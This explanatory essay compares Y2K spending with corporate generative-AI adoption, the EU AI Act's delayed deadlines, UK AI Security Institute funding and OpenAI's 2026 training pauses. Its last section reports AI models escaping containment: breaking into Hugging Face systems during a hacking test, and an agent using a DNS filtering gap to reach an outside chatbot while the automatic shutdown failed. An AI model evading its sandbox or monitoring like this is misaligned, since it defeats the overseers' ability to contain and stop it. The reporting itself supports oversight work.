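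Copying would have worked for some tasks but not others. Umpleby describes the control systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks as among the most worrying. Only six to eight manufacturers made them, so once one utility had found a faulty model, every other utility could look for it. But when a bank's staff had written its billing program themselves over 30 years, no bank abroad had the same program. The committee is also a poor judge of whether the money was well spent, since it held 35 hearings partly to persuade people to spend it.

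### Was Italy as exposed as the United States?

Both sides' arguments depend on how much Italy stood to lose. Defenders of the spending said that Italy relied less on computers, and some evidence supports this. In December 1999, The Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* reported that 7.9 percent of Italians used the internet, compared with 39.3 percent of Americans. The Independent reported that Rome's Y2K committee called the city's lack of complex, interconnected computer systems an advantage.

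Internet use is a poor measure of this danger because the fault was mainly in old programs for accounts, payrolls and bills. Quiggin argues that a less advanced country should have had more old code and therefore more trouble. Spending on computers and telecommunications is a somewhat better measure. Iammarino estimates that this spending was 5.0 percent of Italy's national income in 1999, up from 3.7 percent in 1996. Italy made up 11 percent of the Western European market and Britain 18 percent. By that measure, Italy had about three-fifths as much at risk as Britain, so one would expect less disruption than in an unprepared Britain, but more than almost none.

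A stronger objection to using Italy as the unprepared case is that its most important companies had prepared. l'Unità (1999) reported that Telecom Italia started a Y2K project in 1997, spent more than 300 billion lire on it (about €155 million, or 60 times what the government requested for its committee) and had about 3,000 people ready for New Year's Eve. Italy's energy regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, said in its June 1999 guidelines that the main electricity and gas companies, Enel and Eni, were well advanced in their preparations by the end of 1998. It knew much less about roughly 1,000 small and medium-sized suppliers.

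Foreign companies helped too. Umpleby writes that when Italy's Y2K coordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him the problem had already been fixed. He attributes this to multinationals, which had been working with the utilities without anyone telling the government. Motorola paid for overtime to keep Italian paging and radio networks running over New Year, according to the newspaper report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

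Italy also reduced the harm a failure could cause that night. It cut air traffic to 80 percent of normal and stopped 48 long-distance trains shortly before midnight, The Irish Times reported.

Italy's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if telephone and electricity companies had done nothing. It is better evidence about courts, town halls and small firms, which probably prepared much less and whose failures were tolerable. Quiggin proposed repairing the critical systems and leaving the others until they broke, and Italy came close to doing that, partly by accident.

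Russia and Ukraine are weaker evidence for Quiggin's argument than they first appear. Umpleby reports that engineers learned in spring 1999 that the monitoring systems of nuclear reactors there were not ready for the year 2000, and that American and European organizations then helped repair essential equipment.

### What people could have known in 1999

Whether organizations over-prepared depends on what they could have known when they spent the money. The most important forecast was about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, according to the Senate committee, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent.

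Whether a chip was worth checking depended heavily on the failure rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that checking a chip costs $100 and a failure would cost $10,000. At a failure rate of 2.5 percent, the expected loss from leaving the chip unchecked is $250, so checking is worthwhile. At 0.001 percent, the expected loss is 10 cents, and checking is worthwhile only for a chip whose failure would cost more than $10 million, such as one that could shut down a chemical plant.

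Quiggin thought engineers could have dismissed the chip forecast without tests. Equipment that depends on the right date would fail whenever it lost power and its clock reset, so its owners would have noticed long before 2000. This is a good reason to doubt that 2 or 3 percent of chips would cause trouble. But a manager responsible for a refinery would reasonably want tests as well, and according to the committee, the reassuring tests came at the end of 1999.

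The quiet start to financial year 2000 was useful evidence about accounting software. Officials had treated 1999 as an early test. In January 1999 the head of Action 2000, the British government's Y2K agency, told the BBC that she expected incidents "from today onwards", The Independent reported. But that test did not cover the chips. Gartner's forecast, which the Senate committee reproduced, showed their failures concentrated around January 1, 2000.

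The lack of reported failures does not prove that none were coming. If critical failures were independent and three were expected in 1999, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$), and Gartner's proportions would imply about six more in 2000. However, Quiggin's calculation does rule out the prediction of hundreds of critical failures in ordinary software.

The evidence also came late. Quiggin variously describes it as sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year, but organizations had been spending since about 1995. If a company had spent 70 percent of its Y2K budget by June 1999, acting on the new evidence could have saved only the remaining 30 percent. Whether the company should have started at all depends on the first step of Quiggin's argument, that organizations cope with computer faults, and not on the evidence from 1999.

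IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers* gives the American share as up to $41 billion and says that IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries. These estimates are about 22 percent of IDC's total for world spending and 31 percent of its total for American spending, far below Quiggin's "most". IDC compared what countries spent with what then went wrong, so its estimate measures spending that was unneeded in hindsight, which is not necessarily the same as over-preparation.

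Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* quotes the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission, who compared IDC's complaint to regretting a fire insurance premium because the house did not burn down. The comparison is sound for one house. But if a forecaster predicts that a tenth of a town will burn on a particular night and no uninsured house burns, the forecast was wrong, and the town should ask whether anyone could have known that beforehand.

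On this evidence, repairing critical systems was reasonable given the chip forecast. Much of the late spending on ordinary office systems looks like over-preparation, because by mid-1999 firms could see that others were fixing such faults without much trouble. Nobody has published figures that separate the two kinds of spending.

### Why overspending was safe

Quiggin blames the waste more on incentives inside organizations than on consultants looking for business. Officials who recommended fix on failure would gain little if it saved money and would be blamed if a system failed. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because the checks could be credited if nothing went wrong.

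Suppose that repairing every system costs $10 million, while repairing only the critical ones costs $2 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of a $100 million failure. The cheaper plan has an expected cost of $3 million, so the organization should prefer it. But the official in charge would get no reward for saving the $7 million and would have a 1 percent chance of losing their career, so they pick the $10 million plan.

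Computerworld reports that an IT manager who told senior colleagues they had overspent on Y2K was "promptly called on the carpet" and went back to writing the plans they wanted. After 1 January 2000, an executive at the investment bank Merrill Lynch said he did not think anyone in corporate America was embarrassed by the spending, according to the trade-press report *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*.

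Lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Quiggin argues that American juries had little sympathy for companies that knowingly ignored a small risk, and that this risk was easy for jurors to understand. Congress tried to limit such suits with a law in July 1999, but companies had made most of their plans by then. Quiggin thinks the threat of litigation helps explain why only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response.

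That explanation does not fit all the evidence. The Senate committee notes that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States, and neither country relies on lawsuits as Americans do. Both used computers heavily, so dependence on computers may explain more of the difference between countries than fear of juries does. The argument about officials' incentives does not depend on lawsuits, but it rests mainly on reasoning and a few anecdotes, because no one surveyed managers about their reasons.

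The same incentives had earlier encouraged delay. Programmers had known about the fault for decades, and Umpleby notes that organizations could have made the repairs during normal upgrades. The US Social Security Administration started repairs in the late 1980s, and the Senate committee reported in 1999 that it was among the leading agencies. Most managers put the work off, because a manager who repaired dates in 1988 would have paid for work that a successor got credit for. Quiggin agrees that by the late 1990s it was too late for a cheap, complete repair. Many organizations prepared too little for years and then overspent in a hurry.

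Officials also had little reason to find out afterwards whether they had spent too much. Quiggin found that Australia's 17-page final report on its program did not try to compare costs with benefits. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) noted that there was little analysis of Y2K after January 1, 2000. Quiggin's remedies include requiring reviews after the fact and appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the consensus.

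### The side benefits

Defenders of the spending say it had benefits beyond date repairs. According to the Senate committee, many organizations made their first accurate list of the systems they owned or wrote documentation for old programs. The US Defense Department had not known how many critical systems it had. Companies also replaced old equipment. A 2006 study cited in the National Academies volume found that companies that had invested heavily in technology before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards.

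Much of the equipment would have needed replacing anyway, so less of its cost and benefit can be attributed to Y2K. At a 10 percent discount rate, buying a $100 computer system two years early cost a company about $17, and in return it got two extra years of a better system. The 2006 study has the same selection effect as research on ERP, since companies that invested heavily before 2000 may have been better managed to begin with.

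The work also did some damage. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a column in Communications of the ACM, reports that many repairs introduced new faults. One of them left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours on the night of the rollover. That was probably a worse failure than most in countries that had done little to prepare. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 American department stores, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other equipment, then filed for bankruptcy and named unexpected Y2K costs as one of the causes.

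Practice at handling emergencies was one of the more durable gains. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 US states were on duty together before a single expected hazard, and many communities updated their disaster plans. These preparations would have been useful in a flood or a blackout even if the date fault had been harmless. Quiggin thought that if officials had been more skeptical, some of the money spent on date repairs might have gone to such general disaster preparedness.

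## Generative AI in companies: what surveys and business data show

Companies learned within days of January 1, 2000 whether their date repairs had worked. There is no such date for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code on request), so companies have to judge its value from partial results. Gains from ERP and the cloud took time to appear after an awkward first year, and in Portugal companies that adopted the cloud later did as well as those that adopted it first. Data from 2026 suggest that AI set some groups of companies back at first and helped them later, but there is almost no evidence yet on whether later adopters catch up.

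### How many companies use AI

Estimates of the share of companies using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers ask different people about different things. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks, and ONS, Britain's statistics office, runs a similar survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census rate with rates from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which issues business payment cards.

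| Sample | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| UK businesses with 10 or more staff (ONS) | June 2026 | About 35% |
| Ramp's US customers that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published in early 2026 | 69% |
| Employers of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

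The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as covering more than half of all businesses, but the figure includes only businesses whose payments Ramp can observe.

Use is growing quickly on every measure that goes back far enough to show a trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the Census figure rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025, and the ONS figure was about 12 percent in late 2023. But most adopters still use AI lightly. Only 10 percent of British adopters in the ONS survey said they used it extensively, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of American adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

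In the Portuguese cloud study, first movers were the first 6.8 percent of firms to adopt. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), roughly 5 percent of US businesses were using AI in the winter of 2023–24. By a similar cut-off, those businesses are the early adopters, and a company that starts now is a follower.

### Early costs and later gains

Small businesses that use AI regularly have grown faster, with no sign of a first-year dip. JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) uses bank records of about 124,000 small businesses to compare those that paid for AI month after month with those that only tried it. Regular users had about $47,000 in extra revenue in their first year, about 4 percent of their average previous revenue (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). Their expenses rose by about $31,000. The remaining $16,000 would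 raise the profit margin of a business with $1.2 million in revenue by at most 1.3 percentage points, which fits the Institute's finding that margins hardly changed.

Results differed greatly with the age of the business. In months 13 to 18, firms up to three years old were 6.1 percent ahead of the comparison group and firms aged four to seven were 7.3 percent ahead. Firms aged eight or more had no statistically significant gain at any point. The split was much the same among British firms that adopted the cloud. Chi Mac, who worked on the Institute's study, suggested that older firms' established procedures make AI harder to fit in, but said this couldn't be tested with the data.

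The comparison also has a selection effect. Growing businesses have a reason to keep paying for software that writes their advertisements, and shrinking ones are likely to cancel, so some of the $47,000 probably reflects which businesses were growing anyway.

Large companies come closer to the old pattern of a dip and a recovery. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score AI use at 510 large US companies from their 2016 to 2025 annual reports, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply embedded in the business). They then compared changes in each company's score with changes in its results. Outside the technology sector, companies running pilots had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than companies with no adoption, while those with deep integration had margins 12.6 points higher. Technology companies had no dip. Deeper adoption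 was not associated with higher revenue per employee in either group.

These figures are fragile. The dip is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for trends within each sector. Only 19 companies outside technology reached the top score, and the usual margin in the data is about 12 percent, so AI would have had to double their profits to explain the result. More likely, companies that were already prospering went furthest with AI. Yu and colleagues describe their results only as correlations. Their score measures how deeply a company used AI, not when it started, so companies that began in 2017 and 2024 can have the same score.

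*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 US financial institutions, shows how misleading a plain comparison of adopters with other banks could be. Banks that adopted generative AI were strong performers, but their return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell by 4.28 percentage points relative to a weighted mix of other banks that had followed a similar path beforehand. American banks usually earn a return of 10 to 12 percent, so this would be more than a third of their profits, which is a lot to attribute to new software. The paper interprets the fall as the start of a temporary dip. That may be right, but a permanent loss would look the same at this stage.

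In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

### Early adopters and followers

None of these studies compares companies that adopted AI early with similar companies that adopted it later. A simple comparison would probably favor the early adopters because they were different to begin with. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the first US public companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger, more highly valued and more dependent on intangible assets such as software and brands.

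The gap could plausibly last. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) examines whether firms that took up remote work became more likely to adopt generative AI, and warns that firms that use their experience with one technology to adopt the next may gain a lasting lead over the rest. On this view, moving early gives firms practice at changing how people work, which latecomers cannot buy.

The argument for waiting is that companies mostly rent AI, as they rent the cloud, so a latecomer gets this year's model without having paid for the previous ones. New firms also adopt AI easily. Lichtenberg reports that businesses founded in 2025 reached 10 percent adoption in about six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. This fits the better results of younger firms, which have fewer old procedures to undo. Neither argument has been properly tested, which would require several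 years of accounts from the same firms.

Companies that adopt AI later may also find little to copy so far. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives think most companies have given workers AI tools without figuring out what to do next. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, so later adopters would do better to wait for early adopters' results than to rely on their reasons.

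### Cutting staff before AI can do the work

Some companies have already dismissed people because of what they expect AI to do. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Investments and layoff announcements rose together, and some companies cut staff before investing, to free up money for AI. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the cuts. Employees' comments about AI on Glassdoor, where people review their employers, became much more negative.

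Ma argues that such layoffs are counterproductive, because companies whose employees viewed AI more favorably were also more productive. The causation could run the other way, since people at a thriving company have less reason to fear for their jobs. Still, Angelo (2026) reports that 80 percent of 350 executives in a Gartner survey, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, said they had reduced their workforce, and that the cuts did not correlate with higher returns.

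It is hard to say how many of these cuts AI prompted. Yu and colleagues list about 30,000 job cuts at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell and 4,000 at Block in the first quarter of 2026, and say that almost all the companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. But Fortune (2026) attributed 14,000 cuts at Amazon to trimming corporate bloat. A company's own explanation is weak evidence, because moving to AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people.

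In the wider economy, few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest said it had made no difference. ONS found that among British businesses using AI to improve their operations, 6 percent had fewer staff as a result and 1 percent had more.

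At least two companies have publicly moved back toward human customer service after adopting AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-center jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI voice assistant, then reversed the decision within weeks, apologized and admitted its assessment had been inadequate. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and companies can rehire without announcing it.

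A simple calculation shows how sure a company should be before it cuts first. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and does work worth $150,000, and the company will learn within a year whether AI can already do the job. If it can, dismissing the employee now saves $100,000 compared with waiting. If it can't, the company saves the salary, loses the work, and pays perhaps $70,000 in severance and rehiring costs, for a net loss of $120,000. Cutting first is better only if the probability $p$ that AI can do the job satisfies

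$$100p > 120(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 0.55.$$

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, so their confidence for the typical job was far below 55 percent. A company might reach that level for a narrow task it has already tested, but a pilot would be a cheaper way to find out than a layoff.

### Software companies and early commitment

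Software companies have gone further with AI than companies in any other industry. In 2025, 70 percent of the large software and services companies that Yu and colleagues scored had AI deeply embedded in the business, compared with 11 percent of all the companies in the study. Technology companies with deeply embedded AI had profit margins about 5 percentage points higher than those with little or no adoption, though the gap narrows to 2.6 points after adjusting for trends within each sector. These figures suggest heavy commitment paid off, but many technology companies sell AI as well as use it, so customer demand for their AI products may have raised their margins.

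Companies can also test AI on programming work before depending on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants to rewrite a large program in another programming language. Five engineers costing $250,000 a year each would need a year to do it by hand, for $1.25 million. With AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), four engineers might finish in three and a half months for about $410,000, including $120,000 for the AI. If the attempt fails, the company still has to pay for the rewrite by hand, so trying the agents first is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 33 percent ($0.41 / 1.25$).

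A company needs less confidence to try AI agents on a software rewrite than to dismiss staff, because if the trial fails, the team is still there to do the work by hand. Rewriting also suits AI agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can test one against the other, which few office tasks allow. A company that did not start in 2023 could still benefit, since with good engineers it could run the same trial now.

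Studies of AI go out of date quickly. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in early 2026 about the previous three years, and Yu and colleagues' data stop in 2025. Businesses in the JPMorganChase Institute's results for months 13 to 18 must have begun paying for AI at least a year and a half before the data ended. These studies therefore largely measured the use of older, less capable models. A finding of no effect in 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence about what AI could do for a company in December 2026. It is better evidence of how slowly companies reorganize, since they still have to retrain staff and redesign procedures when models improve.

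### Data centers built ahead of demand

Companies that supply AI have invested much more in its future than companies that use it. According to Yu and colleagues, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have substantially increased their spending on data centers, servers and chips for training and running AI models since 2023. Companies that use AI heavily but do not supply it generally do not invest more in buildings and equipment, probably because they rent AI from suppliers like these.

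The companies planned another large increase in spending for 2026. Google forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice its 2025 total. Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, up from about $72 billion, and Amazon about $200 billion. These three plans total as much as $520 billion, though not all of it is for AI.

Apple has invested much more cautiously, and investors' opinion of that choice has changed with their optimism about AI. Its share price fell in June 2025, when investors found its AI announcements underwhelming. When worries about an AI bubble spread in late 2025 and early 2026, the shares of several large AI companies fell more sharply than Apple's.

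Whether the spending was over-preparation depends on what the companies knew when they committed the money, not on whether their share prices fell. Companies need to be surer of demand when they buy equipment that ages quickly, such as AI chips. Suppose two projects each cost $100 million and would be worth $150 million if customers used them fully from the first day. One buys chips that are obsolete after five years, used or not, and the other buys cable that lasts twenty. At a 10 percent discount rate, if the customers arrive three years late, the cable is still worth about $106 million but the chips only about $52 million. The cable is therefore worth buying either way, but the chips are worth buying only if the chance that customers arrive on time, rather than three years late, is above 49 percent.

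A company would therefore be over-preparing if it kept ordering chips while existing ones sat idle, or if it ordered them far ahead based on a demand forecast it had good reason to doubt, as telecommunications firms had with the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Securing land and power early is easier to defend, because they take years to arrange and keep their value longer than chips. If a company did this, bought its chips in stages, and still lost money because demand grew more slowly than a careful forecast implied, some of its spending would have proved unnecessary only in hindsight.

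Each company may be right to build data centers quickly given what its rivals are doing, even if together they build too much or too soon, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model of a race between two firms. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this is happening, because the best evidence is how fully customers use the existing data centers, and the companies keep most of those figures private.

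## AI rules and safety bodies: how preparation has gone so far

A company can try AI on one task and learn from the result, but safety institutions have to prepare for systems that do not exist yet. They often find out how well they prepared only when a deadline or an accident arrives. In 2026, the European Union postponed the central part of its AI law days before the deadline, and Britain promised more money for the institute it set up in 2023 to test AI models. That year OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models after one of them got past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet.

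### How the AI Act's timetable slipped

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems according to their purpose, banning a few uses and setting requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Companies selling a high-risk system would have to check its training data, document how it works, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee it.

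ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, were still working on the draft. A chatbot fits poorly into a law organized by purpose, because the same model can write poems or rank job applicants. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts apply at different times:

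| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose models** | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Marking AI-generated content, new systems** | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| **Marking AI-generated content, systems already on sale** | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| **Stand-alone high-risk systems** | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| **High-risk systems built into products** | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

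The National Law Review lists hiring, education, credit and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. It warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. The law firm Lewis Silkin likewise advises companies to keep planning for the deadlines in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models late but set them to apply a year before those for stand-alone high-risk systems. Companies could show they met the general-purpose duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in under a year. The high-risk duties depended on technical standards instead. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standards organization has to turn that into tests a company can run. A company that follows an officially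 published standard is then presumed to have complied. Without a standard, each company has to interpret the law itself and may get it wrong.

The standards were late, and the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), acknowledges that member states were also late in setting up the bodies that would supervise companies and assess their systems. According to the amendment, these delays together produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on a text on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*, it took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

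The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set number of months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case that never happened. Parliament and the Council kept only fixed dates. The Commission's approach would protect companies from having to comply before the standards exist, but it would also make their deadline depend on how quickly other people work. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

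### Who gained from the delay

In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 percent of the price in total. A supporting study led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS put the cost of a new quality management system, which the Act also requires, at €193,000 to €330,000. A small company selling one product would therefore spend far more on its internal procedures than on making the product comply. These were forecasts, and lawmakers have since conceded that the burden was heavier than expected.

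Invented figures can illustrate how much a company could have lost by preparing early. Suppose compliance costs €100,000. At a 10 percent discount rate, a company that pays 16 months later saves about €12,000. If the company that prepared early also has to redo a quarter of its work when the standards appear, it spends another €22,000 in present value. Preparing early then costs it about €34,000 more than waiting.

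Waiting was risky, however, because the amendment might have failed or come too late. If an unready company would have lost €400,000 in sales while it caught up, waiting was the better bet only if the probability $q$ of a timely delay satisfied

$$34q > 400(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.92.$$

Few companies could have been that confident in 2025. A company that needed nine months to comply had to start by early November, before the Commission had formally proposed a delay. One that needed two months could have waited until June 2, 2026. That day, the responsible committees in Parliament approved the text by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*. Companies with short lead times therefore gained the most from the postponement. Those with long lead times were right to start, and any work they later had to redo was not over-preparation,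 even though it proved unneeded. A company that did nothing in 2025 and had no reason to expect a delay was lucky.

The details of the amendment also affect how much early work remains useful. Some companies probably did more than they will need to:

- Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI built into a product counts as high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts. A manufacturer that had read the old definition cautiously may have documented systems that now fall outside the high-risk rules.
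- All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, an option previously open only to the smallest. A company with 40 employees that had already built a full one could have spent less.
- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI. They have to take measures to support that understanding.

Other changes help companies that start early. To find out whether a hiring system discriminates by ethnicity, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The AI Act allows the use of such data for these checks under strict safeguards, and lawmakers made clear that companies may do so before the high-risk duties apply. Work done to comply with the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products can also count towards complying with the AI Act. A company that decides its system is not high-risk still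 has to document why, although it now has less to enter in the public register.

The early work most likely to keep its value is a list of the AI systems a company uses, with the purpose and data of each. The list stays useful even if dates or definitions change, and many organizations found that their first accurate inventory of systems was a lasting benefit of their Y2K work. Testing procedures are the riskiest thing to build early because the standards will specify them.

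Applicants and borrowers also lost out from the delay. People whom a hiring system wrongly rejects will wait 16 months longer for the checks that the Act promised, and companies have no reason to count that loss when they judge whether the delay helped them.

### The case for detailed rules

Having the Act in place made later changes faster, although its postponement makes it look like a failure of preparation. Parliament and the Council used the amendment to ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, a use they described as an urgent problem. The amendment, including the ban, went from proposal to law in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

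Rules can also change what companies do before anyone enforces them. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks from models covered by the EU Act and a US law, the TFAIA. It mainly concerns released models, but in some cases extends to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI might have written something similar anyway, since it already had a voluntary framework. The stronger argument for a law is that it also binds companies that would not have volunteered.

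### The AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and advises the government on what it finds.

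DSIT's spending plans allocated the Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is half the total planned for those four years. The announcement followed security incidents involving models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory to work on biological threats.

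DSIT reported in the 2025–26 annual report that the Institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The Institute also offers Inspect, its software for running such tests, for free. These figures show that people use the Institute, but not that it has prevented any harm. The Institute is a DSIT directorate, so the figures are self-reported, and its access depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

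The AI Security Institute's work can help other organizations prepare. It compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. On hacking tests, the Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January, hospitals and banks may therefore have only until May to August before anyone can download a model with it. Developers can monitor how customers use a closed model and block misuse, but they can't do this with a downloaded model. An organization that needs nine months to repair its systems would have to start before the ability appears.

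The Institute costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. If a serious AI-related attack would cost Britain £10 billion (an invented figure), spending £60 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 0.6 percentage points. Whether it does is a matter of judgement, because prevented attacks leave no record.

The time it takes to hire staff strengthens the case for having started early. The Institute took a little over two years to reach its 2026 size. If the government had waited for that summer's incidents and then hired at the same pace, it would not have had 100 technical staff until late 2028. More money might have sped up hiring, but specialists would have been harder to recruit once other governments and companies were also looking for them.

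Had AI progress stalled instead, the government could have cut the budget and moved many of the staff to other work. It would have lost the money already spent, but it would not have been left with anything like Webvan's empty warehouses. The 2025 name change also shows that a government can redirect such a body without passing a law.

Testing carries its own risks. One of the incidents that OpenAI says led it to work on strengthening outside testing was a hacking evaluation by the Institute, in which testers had deliberately given models internet access.

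### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made its 2026 changes after its own controls had failed. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got past the barriers separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main one was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

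In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI also held back its largest planned run. It widened its automated monitoring, which had covered the work it considered most dangerous but not every run in which a model could use tools. Staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert about a serious breach was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to stop the activity.

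OpenAI had a relevant safeguard before July but had not applied it everywhere. It had also foreseen this kind of danger, since its risk framework included a category for models with a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI therefore seems to have under-prepared, although it may reasonably have thought its barriers were strong enough for a test.

The new controls failed within weeks. On September 20, an AI agent working on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.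 If the alert counted as a serious breach, staff took about five times as long to stop the run as the August procedure allowed.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was designing its network controls so that one compromised component would not by itself let a model reach the internet. In September, a model reached it through a single gap in the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI was still putting the August changes in place, so this may reflect unfinished work rather than a bad design. It also shows the weakness of preparing in response to failures, because closing the route used in July's escape, a shared service for downloading software, did not close the one used in September.

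OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and decided not to resume training the model involved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### Safety cases and the new containment

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that something is safe enough to operate. OpenAI already had one for its September training. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring worked, but the model was able to reach the internet.

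Writing down the assumptions was still useful because it gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop when one proved false. A company without a safety case could have dismissed the incident as harmless because the agent had only asked a chatbot questions. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

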